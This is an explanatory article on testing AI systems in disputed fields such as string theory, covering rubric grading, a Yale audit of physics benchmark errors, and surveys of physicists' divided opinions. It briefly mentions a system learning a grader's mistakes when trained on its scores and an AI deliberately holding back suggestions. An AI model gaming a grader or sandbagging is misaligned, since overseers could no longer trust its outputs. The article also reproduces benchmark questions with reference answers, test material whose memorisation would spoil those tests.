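# How to evaluate AI in disputed scientific fields such as string theory

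## What does it mean to test an AI where scientists have no agreed answer?

Researchers usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system by asking it questions and comparing its answers with those that experts already accept. This method works for school mathematics, most undergraduate physics and much research, but it is hard to apply in fields where experts disagree. Physicists have argued for decades about whether string theory describes the world, what quantum mechanics implies about reality, and why certain materials conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. An AI system will readily answer questions on these topics, but there are no agreed answers to check its responses against.

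An ordinary test of an AI system has questions, reference answers, a grader and a score. A reference answer is the one the test's makers treat as correct. The grader, which scores the system's output, may be a specialist, a short program that checks whether two numbers match, or an AI judge, which is a language model (a system trained on a large amount of text to produce text) instructed to grade answers. The score is usually the share of questions on which the output matches the reference answer. A fixed set of questions with a scoring rule is called a benchmark.

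People who build benchmarks call the correct answer the ground truth, but they usually take it from specialists, a textbook or a published result. It therefore records what experts agree on, which may differ from what is true. This difference doesn't matter for the charge of the electron, because any well-equipped laboratory can repeat the measurements behind the agreement. String theory includes some questions where the difference matters a good deal and others where it doesn't.

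### What string theory proposes

In the standard account of matter, an electron is a point with no size. String theorists propose that electrons and all other particles are tiny vibrating strings, and that the way a string vibrates determines which particle it appears to be. The idea is attractive because it avoids a problem with gravity. Physicists describe the very small with quantum mechanics and gravity with Einstein's general relativity, but combining the two in the usual way gives infinite results. *String theory to the rescue* (Polchinski, 2015) traces these infinities to the effective strength of gravity at short distances. At a distance *d* it is proportional to *G*/*d*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, so it grows without limit as *d* shrinks to zero. A string is spread out, which smears the interaction over a small region and prevents the infinities. The theory also contains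 a graviton, the particle that would carry gravity, although nobody designed it to. The theory is hard to test because strings may be too small to detect. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong near the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³³ centimetres, while the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches about 10⁻¹⁷ centimetres. Probing shorter distances takes higher energies, and no planned accelerator would close that gap of sixteen powers of ten. Strings could be larger than the Planck length, which *Status of Superstring and M-Theory* (2008) treats only as a natural first guess for their size, but the paper still says that signs of them at the collider would be astonishing.

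### Three questions about the same shapes

The most studied version of string theory is consistent only in ten dimensions of space and time, and we observe four. String theorists suppose that the other six are curled up too small to notice, most often in a shape called a Calabi–Yau threefold. These shapes raise very different kinds of questions.

Some of the questions are settled. A single equation of degree five defines a Calabi–Yau shape called the quintic threefold, and mathematicians have long wanted to know how many rational curves, the simplest kind, lie on it. There are 2,875 of degree one (straight lines) and 609,250 of degree two. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1991, the physicist Philip Candelas announced that his group had used string theory to derive a count of 317,206,375 for degree three. The mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had used a different method and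 got 2,682,549,425. According to the physicist Brian Greene, quoted by Manin (2014) in *Forgotten Motives*, the two camps argued for days, and about a month later an email went round with the subject line "Physics Wins!" Ellingsrud and Strømme had found an error in their computer code, and the corrected program gave Candelas's number. Dang (2014), in *Rational Curves on Calabi-Yau Threefolds*, credits the mathematician Maxim Kontsevich with confirming the string theorists' count for degree four (242,467,530,000), and according to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024), Alexander Givental proved the physicists' general statement in 1996.

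A test maker today can safely use 317,206,375 as the reference answer. If someone had written the same test during that month in 1991 and trusted the mathematicians, who were the specialists in counting curves, the reference answer would have been wrong and the grader would have rejected the correct one. The disagreement ended quickly because both camps agreed to settle it by rechecking the calculations until they matched.

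For other open questions, everyone agrees how to check an answer. One example is whether the number of different Calabi–Yau threefolds is finite or infinite, where two count as the same if one can be bent and stretched into the other. *Identifying equivalent Calabi–Yau topologies* (Jejjala, Taylor and Turner, 2022) calls this a fundamental open question, and *Updates on Calabi-Yau manifolds from pairs of non-compact Calabi-Yau manifolds* (Lee, 2026) still listed it as open in August 2026. Informed opinion leans towards "finite". Mathematicians have proved that one large class, the elliptic threefolds, contains only finitely many types. Jejjala and colleagues report that 99.994% of the threefolds in the largest catalogue show the structure that defines this class, which they regard as fairly strong evidence. Mathematicians would not accept informed opinion as an answer, but they would accept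 a proof of finiteness, or an infinite family of examples with a proof that they all differ.

Such a family already exists for a looser definition of the shapes. Lee describes how Kenji Hashimoto and Taro Sano constructed, for every positive whole number *a*, a threefold whose second Betti number (roughly, a count of its independent two-dimensional holes) equals *a* + 3. Each *a* gives a different count and therefore a different shape, so the family is infinite. These threefolds lack a geometric property called Kähler, which the shapes in the usual string-theory constructions have, so the original question remains open. The result still shows what a referee would look for in an answer, and why the wording of a test matters, since the answer is known to be "infinitely many" if the question omits the word "Kähler".

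Nobody knows the answer to the question that mentions "Kähler", so a test maker has no reference answer for it. A system that replies "finitely many" is making a guess that many specialists would also make, and it should not get credit for knowing the answer. If a system supplies a proof, the grader can check it.

Whether string theory describes nature is a disputed question, in that competent experts who know the same evidence persistently answer it differently. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Is string theory BS or the most promising theory in physics?* (2026), the string theorist Christian Ferko called the question open, said he was 70 to 80 percent confident that the theory describes our world, and added that his colleagues would give other figures. Asked how physicists could ever learn that string theory does not describe our universe, Ferko suggested searching through every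 possible way of curling up the extra dimensions, but conceded that nobody can do that at present. Polchinski argued that because the Planck length is so far beyond the reach of experiments, physicists will have to judge string theory while it is unfinished for an unusually long time, using different standards than they would for a finished theory. Critics doubt that those standards can show what he wanted them to show. Experts therefore lack both an agreed answer and an agreed procedure for finding one, whereas the curve counters of 1991 had an agreed procedure from the start.

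### Four things to grade

A tester who goes ahead anyway has to decide which parts of the system's output to grade. These could be the answer (a number or a statement of fact), the argument for a conclusion, the account of who holds which view and why, or the verdict on which side is right. One reply can contain all four, and their quality can vary a lot.

Suppose a tester asks how many rational curves of degree three a general quintic threefold contains, and whether the number tells us anything about the truth of string theory. Here is an invented reply:

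> There are 317,206,375 such curves. String theorists found the number first, and mathematicians later confirmed it. Supporters of string theory value it as a consistent quantum theory of gravity. Critics object that no experiment has confirmed any prediction specific to it, and that it allows so many possible universes that perhaps none ever will. But a false theory could not have produced the right number of curves, so string theory is probably the true theory of our world.

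The answer is right, and a program could confirm that by matching a single number.

The argument is bad because the number of curves on a quintic threefold is a fact of geometry and would be the same in a universe without strings. Ferko also tells the Berkeley story in the Clearer Thinking interview, where he presents it as having nothing to do with modelling our universe. A program that only matches numbers would miss the fault. In *Grading the Unspoken*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that current benchmarks mostly match final answers or offer a fixed set of choices, and so cannot tell valid reasoning from a remembered pattern. Their own test uses a five-level rubric, a written list of qualities or steps that earn points. An answer earns credit for a correct statement, for naming the relevant concept, for a chain of reasoning that connects the concept to the conclusion, for supplying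 the steps that experts usually leave unsaid, and, as a bonus, for wider understanding such as knowing where a result stops applying. Under a rubric like this, the invented reply would earn the point for the correct count but not the point for reasoning, because it argues from the count to the truth of the theory.

Grading with a rubric still requires experts to agree, on the steps as well as the final answer. They generally can for a calculation, but they may not agree on whether string theory is true. Ferko counts each mathematical consistency check that the theory has passed as some evidence that it describes our world. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that passing means less if people can adjust a theory until it passes, and Ferko replied that the ten-dimensional theory leaves almost nothing to adjust. Anyone who writes a rubric with a point for "cites the consistency checks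 as support" is taking Ferko's side in this dispute.

The invented reply's description of the dispute is decent. It gives each side a reason that its members do give, and a grader can check this against their writing, whatever the grader thinks of string theory. But it deserves a deduction because it confuses two meanings of string theory. Ferko separates string theory as a candidate description of our universe from string theory as a broad collection of ideas and mathematical tools that grew out of that project, and most of the public criticism concerns only the candidate description. This confusion leads to the reply's bad argument, which credits the curve count to the description of the universe when it was a success for the tools.

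The remaining claim is the reply's verdict that string theory is "probably the true theory of our world". Ferko would agree with the verdict but reject the only reason the reply gives for it. If a tester graded the verdict against Ferko's opinion, the system would get full marks for a conclusion its evidence doesn't support. A critic of string theory would mark the same verdict wrong, and the tester couldn't learn from either mark whether the system had reasoned well.

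### Why agreement is a poor substitute for correctness

Even when scientists have no agreed answer, a tester can easily score an AI's verdict by using the majority opinion as the reference answer or by letting the grader decide whether the verdict is correct.

Majority opinion is a good guide to the number of curves because experts agree on 317,206,375 after separate calculations confirmed it. On a disputed question no such check has taken place, so a majority shows only what the people polled believe. Ferko estimates that almost everyone in his own branch of theoretical physics works on string theory in the broad sense, which he explains by saying that researchers "vote with their feet". A poll of that branch would therefore reach mostly people who found the subject promising enough to enter it and stay. A poll of all physicists might produce the opposite majority without any new evidence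 about the universe.

Language models learn from what people have written, so the most common published opinion is probably also the easiest for them to reproduce, and a high score might reflect little else. The scoring also penalises the most valuable result, because an AI system loses points if the minority is right and it works out why.

Scoring a system by whether it agrees with the grader has the same weakness, but the score depends on fewer people's opinions. Polchinski thought that physicists had already learned enough to work out what happens at the Planck length. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder is, by Ferko's account, critical of essentially every approach to quantum gravity. Two graders with those opinions would give opposite marks to the same verdict, and each mark would measure how closely the system's opinion resembled the grader's. An AI judge would make marking cheaper and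 more uniform, but its leanings come from its training and the instructions someone wrote for it, and they are harder to see than a physicist's.

The problem grows if developers also use the scores for training. A system rewarded for satisfying a grader will tend to learn whatever satisfies that grader, including the grader's mistakes. A grader in Berkeley in 1991 who relied on the mathematicians' program would have trained a system to answer 2,682,549,425. That error lasted about a month because a second calculation gave a different answer. No second calculation exists to expose a mistaken verdict on string theory, so training could keep rewarding it for years.

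## Why is AI easier to test in physics than in most fields?

In most of physics, unlike in the dispute over string theory, researchers can reach an answer in more than one way. They can repeat a measurement, derive a result by another route, or try a formula on a special case whose answer they already know. When two physicists get different results, they usually agree on what to check next. So a test maker can write a reference answer and expect other physicists either to accept it or to show where it is wrong.

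### How physicists catch errors

Experiments settle many disagreements because the results don't depend on who runs them. A laboratory that gets an unusual value has to find a fault in its equipment or persuade other laboratories to measure the same value.

Mathematical answers can also be checked on paper. Suppose three identical balls sit on a smooth table with a rope tied around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight *P*, and we want to find the tension in the rope. One solver writes *P*/(3√6) and another writes √6*P*/18. These different-looking answers are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this, whatever they think of the two solvers.

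The rope problem comes from PHYBench, a benchmark with questions up to Physics Olympiad level. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, their report on a Yale-led audit of physics benchmarks. They also found a PHYBench question with a wrong reference answer. A reader can expose the mistake by checking a limiting case, which means setting some quantity to a special value and seeing whether the formula still makes sense.

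In that question, two spacecraft travel through a flowing medium, both at the same speed relative to the medium. An observer outside sees them moving at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, with an angle α between their paths, and the solver must find the slowest speed *u* at which the medium could be flowing. The reference answer simplified to zero. But if the medium were at rest, the observer would see both ships moving at the same speed, so zero can only be right when *v*₁ = *v*₂. GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model from the company OpenAI, gave this answer instead:

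*u* = *c*²|γ₁ − γ₂| / √(γ₁²*v*₁² + γ₂²*v*₂² − 2γ₁γ₂*v*₁*v*₂ cos α)

Here *c* is the speed of light, and γ for each ship is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The formula correctly gives zero when the two speeds are equal and a positive number when they differ. Many wrong formulas would pass the same check, so a careful grader would also want the derivation. One line of relativity gives the condition that both ships have the same speed relative to the medium, and the formula above gives the smallest *u* that satisfies it.

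Physicists can also reject some wrong answers on general principles, without knowing the right one. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 research-level problems in condensed matter theory, the study of how large numbers of particles behave together in materials. Some of the AI systems' wrong answers violated a basic symmetry of the physical system, and others scaled in a way that made no physical sense.

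These checks settle arguments because physicists accept them before they know whose answer will fail them. The mathematicians in the Berkeley dispute could correct their curve count without first changing their views on string theory.

### Normal science and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a general account of why some fields are easier to judge than others. He wanted to know which parts of AI safety research people could hand over to AI systems and still check. He argues that work is easiest to judge when the goal is to improve a single number, such as a language model's error in predicting text.

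Carlsmith's next group, normal science, includes physics, biology and neuroscience. Scientists in these fields ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or whether a hypothesis fits the data. He still thinks people have judged this kind of work fairly well, because recognised experts have reached a lot of consensus and made clear progress. He attributes this to experiments, which let scientists test and refine their ideas, and to formal methods, the ways people check mathematics and logic. He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of checking are so strong.

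Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people have to judge by thinking and arguing, because neither experiment nor formal methods can settle it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. A forecast about the distant future has a correct answer, but it comes too late to help anyone judge the forecast today. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good while disagreeing about the conclusions, but Carlsmith finds this only slightly reassuring, because disagreement in these fields is widespread and hard to resolve. In a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he said that settling things by argument "feels a little underpowered".

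Some questions in physics are easier to check than others. Carlsmith notes that debates in theoretical physics are harder to resolve when they yield no testable predictions, although mathematics can still help. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, since physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. By the same standard, counting curves on a Calabi–Yau shape belongs with normal science. Whether string theory describes our universe is, for now, a question much closer to philosophy, even though physicists are debating it.

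A reader of the essay objected that normal science depends heavily on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal to each other. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. The reader suspected that the shorter figure was actually the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would reproduce both numbers, so somebody has to notice that one of them measures the wrong thing.

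Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking. But he classifies research by the tools available for judging it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. If an AI system suggested that the two experiments measured different things, biologists could plausibly design a test to find out.

The reader then raised a harder problem. A scientist can usually confirm an AI system's report that a paper is missing a key idea, but not a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that, provided the system isn't deliberately holding back, people face much the same difficulty whenever they want good suggestions from AI, including suggestions for building better AI. His answer serves his aim of comparing fields, but people who build tests still have the problem. Physicists can confirm an error in a reference answer once someone reports it, but they can't assume an answer is right just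 because nobody has reported an error.

### What the Yale audit found

By 2026, the best AI systems had low scores on the leading physics benchmarks, which suggested that they still struggled with advanced physics. But some physicists who used these systems in their own work were reporting strong results. Ansari and colleagues tried to find out whether the low scores were due to the systems or the tests.

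They examined six benchmarks and used only written questions with a definite final answer. Three consist of exercise and exam problems: UGPhysics for undergraduate physics, PHYBench, and PRISM-Physics for more advanced work. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test), the CMT-Benchmark of Pan and colleagues, and CritPt, which covers most areas of current physics research.

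The auditors were faculty members and graduate researchers, and the organisers matched them to questions in their own subfields. An auditor first decided whether the question was well posed and its reference answer correct. If not, the auditor recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise the auditor checked the AI system's answer and recorded a model error if it was wrong, or a grader error if it was correct but the grader had rejected it.

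On four of the benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They attributed 143 failures to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and found defects in 30 of 50 and 21 of 56, respectively.

Many of the grader errors were crude. PHYBench's automatic grader gave no credit for the rope tension *P*/(3√6) because it failed to match it to the equivalent reference answer. PRISM-Physics's grader rejected a four-part solution to a problem about a diver entering the water, although the human reviewer described the solution as identical to the reference.

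Ansari and colleagues then removed the defective questions from four of the benchmarks and repaired those in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt where they could. They used an AI judge to score new answers. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts at each question, except for the earlier CritPt score, which uses five.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
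|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Other systems also improved, but the corrected tests still separated strong systems from weaker ones. On the corrected CritPt questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6% and a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 28.2%.

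GPT-5.6-Sol also made real mistakes, and the usual checks caught them. In one CMT-Benchmark question, it accepted the claim that a certain system conducts electricity without resistance (superconducts) in all four attempts. But the question allowed a limiting case in which electrons cannot hop between sites, and the system doesn't superconduct if its electrons can't move. In an HLE-Physics question about an exploding projectile, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed. That rule describes all the fragments at a single moment, but they may land at different times.

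### How an expert repairs a question

One of the repaired CritPt questions concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet made of spins, which are tiny quantum magnets that sit at the corners of a honeycomb and interact with their neighbours. The solver had to give the number of lowest-energy states in a small version of this magnet and their energy to three decimal places. The question included the strength of every interaction, which was 1, but did not include the formula for the energy.

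That omission matters because physicists describe a spin in two common ways, with a Pauli matrix σ or with a spin operator *S*, which equals σ/2. Each interaction multiplies two spins, so a solver who uses *S* gets an energy four times smaller than a solver who uses σ. Both solvers count the same number of states, and both can do all the physics correctly, but at least one of them will fail to match the reference energy. The expert fixed the question by writing out the energy formula with Pauli matrices, which left only one answer without making the problem easier.

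Other repairs changed the question more. A CMT-Benchmark question asked which of four statements about a quantum magnet were true, and the reference answer listed (a) and (c). Statement (c) was that the correlation between two spins decays exponentially with distance. But in the setting described, an outside field tilts all the spins the same way, so even distant spins stay correlated. The auditor rewrote (c) to subtract this shared tilt, which made it true, and limited (b) to the case without the field, which made it true as well. The new reference answer was (a), (b) and (c). GPT-5.6-Sol had answered (a) and (b) to the original wording and gave all three for the new one. The repaired question is physically correct, but not quite the same as the original.

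Specialists wrote many faulty questions even though Pan and colleagues had asked for unambiguous problems with a single verifiable answer, and had a second expert review each problem that none of the AI systems available to the writers could solve. But the writers also tried their questions on those systems and revised the questions to make them harder. This can favour bad questions, because even a perfect solver will fail a question whose reference answer is wrong. Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best system solved only 30% of their problems, and concluded that language models could not yet work as research assistants. Faulty questions may have accounted for part of that low score.

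The audit shows that reference answers can be unreliable, because experts had written and approved many questions that were wrong or ambiguous. But in physics, other experts could find and explain the faults, and usually fix them. They repaired 29 of the 30 defective questions in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of the 21 in CritPt. Experts could not supply the missing answer on string theory this way.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

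The audit was better at finding answers that graders had wrongly rejected than answers they had wrongly accepted. On UGPhysics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics, the auditors did not examine the 252 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed in the runs used to choose cases. A model can pass a question by matching a wrong reference answer, and correcting such cases would lower its score. The selection was also uneven, because GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics, while a single failure on UGPhysics or PRISM-Physics sent the question to the auditors.

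Graders accepted some answers to faulty questions. In the published results from before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.5% on the 100 UGPhysics questions, so the grader accepted 346 of its 400 attempts. The auditors later kept 82 of those questions, which at four attempts each account for at most 328 accepted answers. At least 18 of the accepted answers were therefore to questions that the auditors rejected as defective.

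The scores before and after also come from different sets of questions, which matters most for HLE-Physics. The original 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 or 96 correct answers. The same number correct on the 116 remaining questions would give a score of about 82%, higher than the 78.7% GPT-5.6-Sol achieved. Removing the 86 questions that the auditors judged defective could therefore explain the whole increase, so the increase is only as reliable as their judgment. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the physics correctly when the reference answer was wrong, so the removed questions weren't simply the hard ones. On PHYBench, removing 13 questions could have raised the score only from 26.5% to about 30%, so better grading must account for most of the rise to 90.2%.

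The CritPt result is harder to check. The official reference answers are not public, so Ansari and colleagues worked out their own and used them to grade GPT-5.6-Sol on the 56 questions they audited. It scored 82.6% before they had repaired any wording. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, gave the model 32.3% on all 70 questions. Even if the model had failed all 14 unaudited questions, that would mean a score of only about 40% on the 56 audited ones. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in grading. That seems plausible given the errors they found elsewhere, but they couldn't test this directly because Artificial Analysis doesn't publish its decision on each question.

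Some outside evidence supports a high score. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic, another AI developer, had experts correct 31 CritPt problem statements and that its own model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Anthropic used a different model, judge and set of corrections, and it has an interest in high scores, but its experts also found that the test needed many corrections.

The auditors also may not have been fully independent. A single reviewer checked each CritPt problem and could use AI tools, but had to verify the result independently. On the four benchmarks where auditors looked only at failures, they were physics PhD students who saw the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review. A fluent solution may persuade a reader who would have reached a different answer alone, and there is no way to tell from the audit how often that happened.

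It does show how often the human reviewers disagreed. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and chose different labels for 56 of them. In 34 cases, they disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In the other 22, or 11% of the questions with two reviews, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. A third review resolved every disagreement. The exact scores are still debatable, but probably not the conclusion that the old scores were too low. Readers can check that a grader rejected a correct answer by working through the rope problem.

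### Where agreement stops helping

Agreement among physicists lets a tester write an answer key, but it doesn't guarantee that the key is correct. Experts had backed the reference answers in CMT-Benchmark before the auditors began, and the auditors replaced some of those answers with ones that other experts now support. A later audit could find mistakes in the replacements too. Each independent check makes an undetected error less likely, but less so if the checkers share the same wrong assumption.

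The agreement also covers only part of physics. All six benchmarks consist of questions meant to have one definite answer, and the auditors discarded those they couldn't make precise. Physicists spend much of their time getting to such questions, for example by choosing assumptions or deciding what is worth calculating. Ansari and colleagues also tried AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents didn't fully solve any of them, and made considerably less progress than similar agents that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics.

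## Where do scientists keep disagreeing, and how deep does it go?

The Yale auditors could repair most of the faulty questions because other physicists would accept the corrections. But specialists have disagreed for decades about some of the best-known questions in physics. Two recent surveys show how widely their opinions vary, but they show less about why the disagreements last. Test makers also need to know the reasons, because new evidence could supply a reference answer for some disputed questions but probably not for others.

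### The Big Mysteries Survey

The American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* polled its readers and the society's members online from 28 July to 9 September 2025. The poll had ten questions, and 1,675 people responded. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Five of the questions were about cosmology: what "the Big Bang" means, why the early universe was so uniform, what explains the extra gravity usually attributed to dark matter, what is speeding up the universe's expansion, and why two ways of measuring the expansion rate disagree. Two were about what happens to matter that falls into a black hole and whether the information it carries is lost. The rest were about why the constants of nature permit life, which interpretation of quantum mechanics is most likely correct, and which theory is the best candidate for uniting quantum mechanics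 with gravity.

Only one answer in the survey had the support of more than two-thirds of respondents. For 68.4%, the Big Bang means that the universe evolved from a hot, dense state, which leaves open whether time had a beginning. Afshordi remarks in *Do Physicists Have Faith?* (2026) that the survey's clearest agreement was about uncertainty. Another 24% said that the Big Bang means an absolute beginning of time, and some who chose "other" complained that the question was about terminology.

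Opinion was much more divided on dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion. Dark energy that changes over time got 25.9%, and a cosmological constant, which never changes, got 24.0%. The gap of 31 people is about the size of the statistical error. On quantum mechanics, 35.7% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, in which an object has several possible states at once until a measurement leaves it in one of them. Many worlds came second among the named interpretations, with 11.0%. Its supporters think every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe.

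The most common response on quantum gravity was "no opinion", at 28.7%. String theory was the most popular specific answer at 18.9%, ahead of the view that gravity is not quantum (17.7%) and loop quantum gravity, a rival theory (12.7%). If a test maker used string theory as the reference answer because it was the most popular theory, 81% of these respondents would be marked wrong.

### What an open survey shows about specialists

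Afshordi and colleagues warn that their respondents were not a random sample of physicists. People who enjoy arguing about string theory may have been more eager to take part. According to Gizmodo's *One of the Largest Physics Surveys Ever Finds No One Agrees*, about 20% of respondents called themselves science enthusiasts, while only 10% were scientists studying gravity.

The specialists did differ in at least one respect, being readier to pick a side on quantum gravity, though this doesn't mean they agreed with each other. Afshordi and colleagues report that just 12 gravity researchers chose "no opinion" on the question. If gravity researchers made up a tenth of the sample, that is about 7% of them, compared with 28.7% of everyone. Most of the people without an opinion therefore worked on something else.

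A smaller survey gives a better idea of specialist opinion. Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025) put similar questions to participants at a 2024 conference on black holes, and 85 of the 151 completed the form (*Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*). String theory again came first among the named theories, with 21%, and 68% again gave the modest reading of the Big Bang. But only 9% said that gravity is not quantum, half the share in the open survey. A conference sample has its own bias too. In this one, 17% preferred black holes left over from the early universe as the explanation of dark matter, compared with 5.4% of the magazine's respondents.

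The newsletter *Science by majority* reports a new analysis of the magazine's data, which found that most of the disagreement was among professional researchers. Together with the conference results, this makes it unlikely that the enthusiasts caused the splits. The exact percentages are much less certain, and 18.9% is not a reliable estimate of the share of specialists who believe in string theory.

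### What quantum physicists told Nature

The journal *Nature* surveyed specialists by emailing more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and inviting people at a meeting for the theory's hundredth anniversary. Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, reports the answers of the 1,101 who responded. The response rate was low, roughly 7%, and researchers who care about interpretation may have been more likely to reply.

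In *Nature*'s survey, 36% chose the Copenhagen interpretation. Next came approaches that treat quantum theory as a description of what people know (17%), many worlds (15%), and pilot-wave theory, in which particles follow definite paths guided by a wave (7%). When asked how sure they were, only 24% said their choice was the correct interpretation. The other options were to call it adequate, or to call it merely a useful tool or the best they knew of.

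Supporters of the same interpretation often disagreed about what it implies. Of those who chose Copenhagen, 29% thought that the wavefunction, the mathematical description of an object's quantum state, represents something real, while 63% thought that it only gives information about likely measurements. *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of Gibney's article, includes a question about whether an unobserved electron sent towards a screen with two slits passes through both. Of the respondents, 31% said yes, 14% said no, and 48% said the question was meaningless. Almost half of the specialists would therefore see no correct option in a yes-or-no test item on this question.

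The result also depends on which experts are asked. Almost half of the experimental physicists favoured Copenhagen, but only 20% of respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory did. A test maker would therefore find a clearer favourite by polling experimental physicists than by polling the people who study the question. Younger physicists are not settling on an answer either. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks the results down by career stage and finds a mixture of views in every generation.

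### Measuring the size of a split

The share of the leading answer is a crude measure of disagreement, because it ignores how the other answers are distributed. A leader with 40% might face two rivals with 30% each or twenty rivals with 3% each. The effective number of positions takes all the shares into account:

*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Each *p* is the share of people who hold a given position. The sum in brackets is the chance that two people picked at random hold the same position. If everyone agrees, the sum is 1 and so is *N*. With four camps of equal size, each share is 0.25, the sum is 0.25 and *N* is 4. If the four camps are unequal, *N* is between 1 and 4, because a tiny camp adds very little to it. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

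The calculation below for quantum gravity covers the 994 people in the Big Mysteries Survey who chose a named answer. It excludes "other" and "no opinion" because they are not positions.

| Answer | People | *p* | *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | 315 | 0.317 | 0.1004 |
| Gravity is not quantum | 295 | 0.297 | 0.0881 |
| Loop quantum gravity | 212 | 0.213 | 0.0455 |
| Asymptotic safety | 88 | 0.089 | 0.0078 |
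| Causal sets | 47 | 0.047 | 0.0022 |
| Hořava–Lifshitz gravity | 21 | 0.021 | 0.0004 |
| Causal dynamical triangulations | 16 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

The squares add up to about 0.245, so *N* is 1/0.245, or 4.1. Seven answers were on offer, and opinion was as divided as it would be among four equal camps. The same method gives these figures for other questions, with the 2024 conference for comparison:

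| Question | Open survey | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the Big Bang | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Dark energy | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Interpretation of quantum mechanics | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Quantum gravity | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The conference figures are all a little lower, but this is weak evidence that specialists agree more. Small samples tend to give lower figures because chance makes the shares more uneven. Only 38 people at the conference named an approach to quantum gravity, and 38 people drawn at random from the open survey's 994 would typically also give a figure of about 3.8.

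The result also depends on which answers count as the same position. For dark matter, *N* is 5.2 if each of the six named answers is a separate position. It falls to 1.8 if low-mass particles, high-mass particles, ancient black holes and a hybrid of several explanations all count as "some kind of dark matter". That grouping is doubtful, because the hybrid could include changing the law of gravity. Anyone who publishes an effective number should therefore publish the grouping with it.

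*N* measures how widely opinions are spread, which is only one part of how deep a disagreement goes. It is the same for four camps whose members might easily change their minds as for four whose members never will. The value of 3.4 for quantum mechanics counts all Copenhagen supporters as one camp, although *Nature* found that they disagree about whether the wavefunction is real. Dark energy and quantum mechanics have similar values of *N*, but cosmologists know what to measure next and interpreters of quantum mechanics mostly don't.

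### Five reasons why disputes last

Some disagreements persist because scientists lack data. For example, they disagree about whether dark energy is a cosmological constant or a changing field. If it is a constant, every cubic metre of empty space always contains the same amount of it, whereas the amount in a changing field rises or falls. Each possibility gives the universe a different history of expansion. Astronomers can reconstruct that history by mapping galaxies at different distances, because light from more distant galaxies left them longer ago. Both camps accept this method, but the measurements aren't yet precise enough to settle the question.

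Opinion may already be changing as new data arrive. At the 2024 conference, 38% chose the constant and 16% a changing field. In 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies, produced stronger hints that dark energy changes, and the magazine's respondents then slightly favoured a changing field. Afshordi and colleagues suggest DESI as one possible reason for the shift, although the two surveys also reached different people. More data should settle the dispute if dark energy changes a lot, but if it changes very slowly, measurements could remain consistent with both views for a long time.

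**Scientists can interpret plentiful data differently.** Physicists have studied high-temperature superconductors since 1986. The best-known ones contain layers of copper and oxygen. Physicists agree that the electrons in them form pairs, and largely agree on the shape of the pairs, but not on what holds the pairs together. In ordinary superconductors, crystal vibrations do. Many specialists think that magnetic interactions between the electrons are the main cause of pairing in the copper materials, while others give vibrations a larger part.

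The same measurement can support both sides. When experimenters knock electrons out of these materials with light and plot their energy against their momentum, the curve has a kink, which shows that the electrons are interacting with something at a particular energy. Some physicists identified it as a vibration and others as a magnetic excitation, since both occur at about that energy. More curves with the same kink would not settle the disagreement. Physicists need an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results, or a calculation reliable enough to show what each mechanism would produce in a real material.

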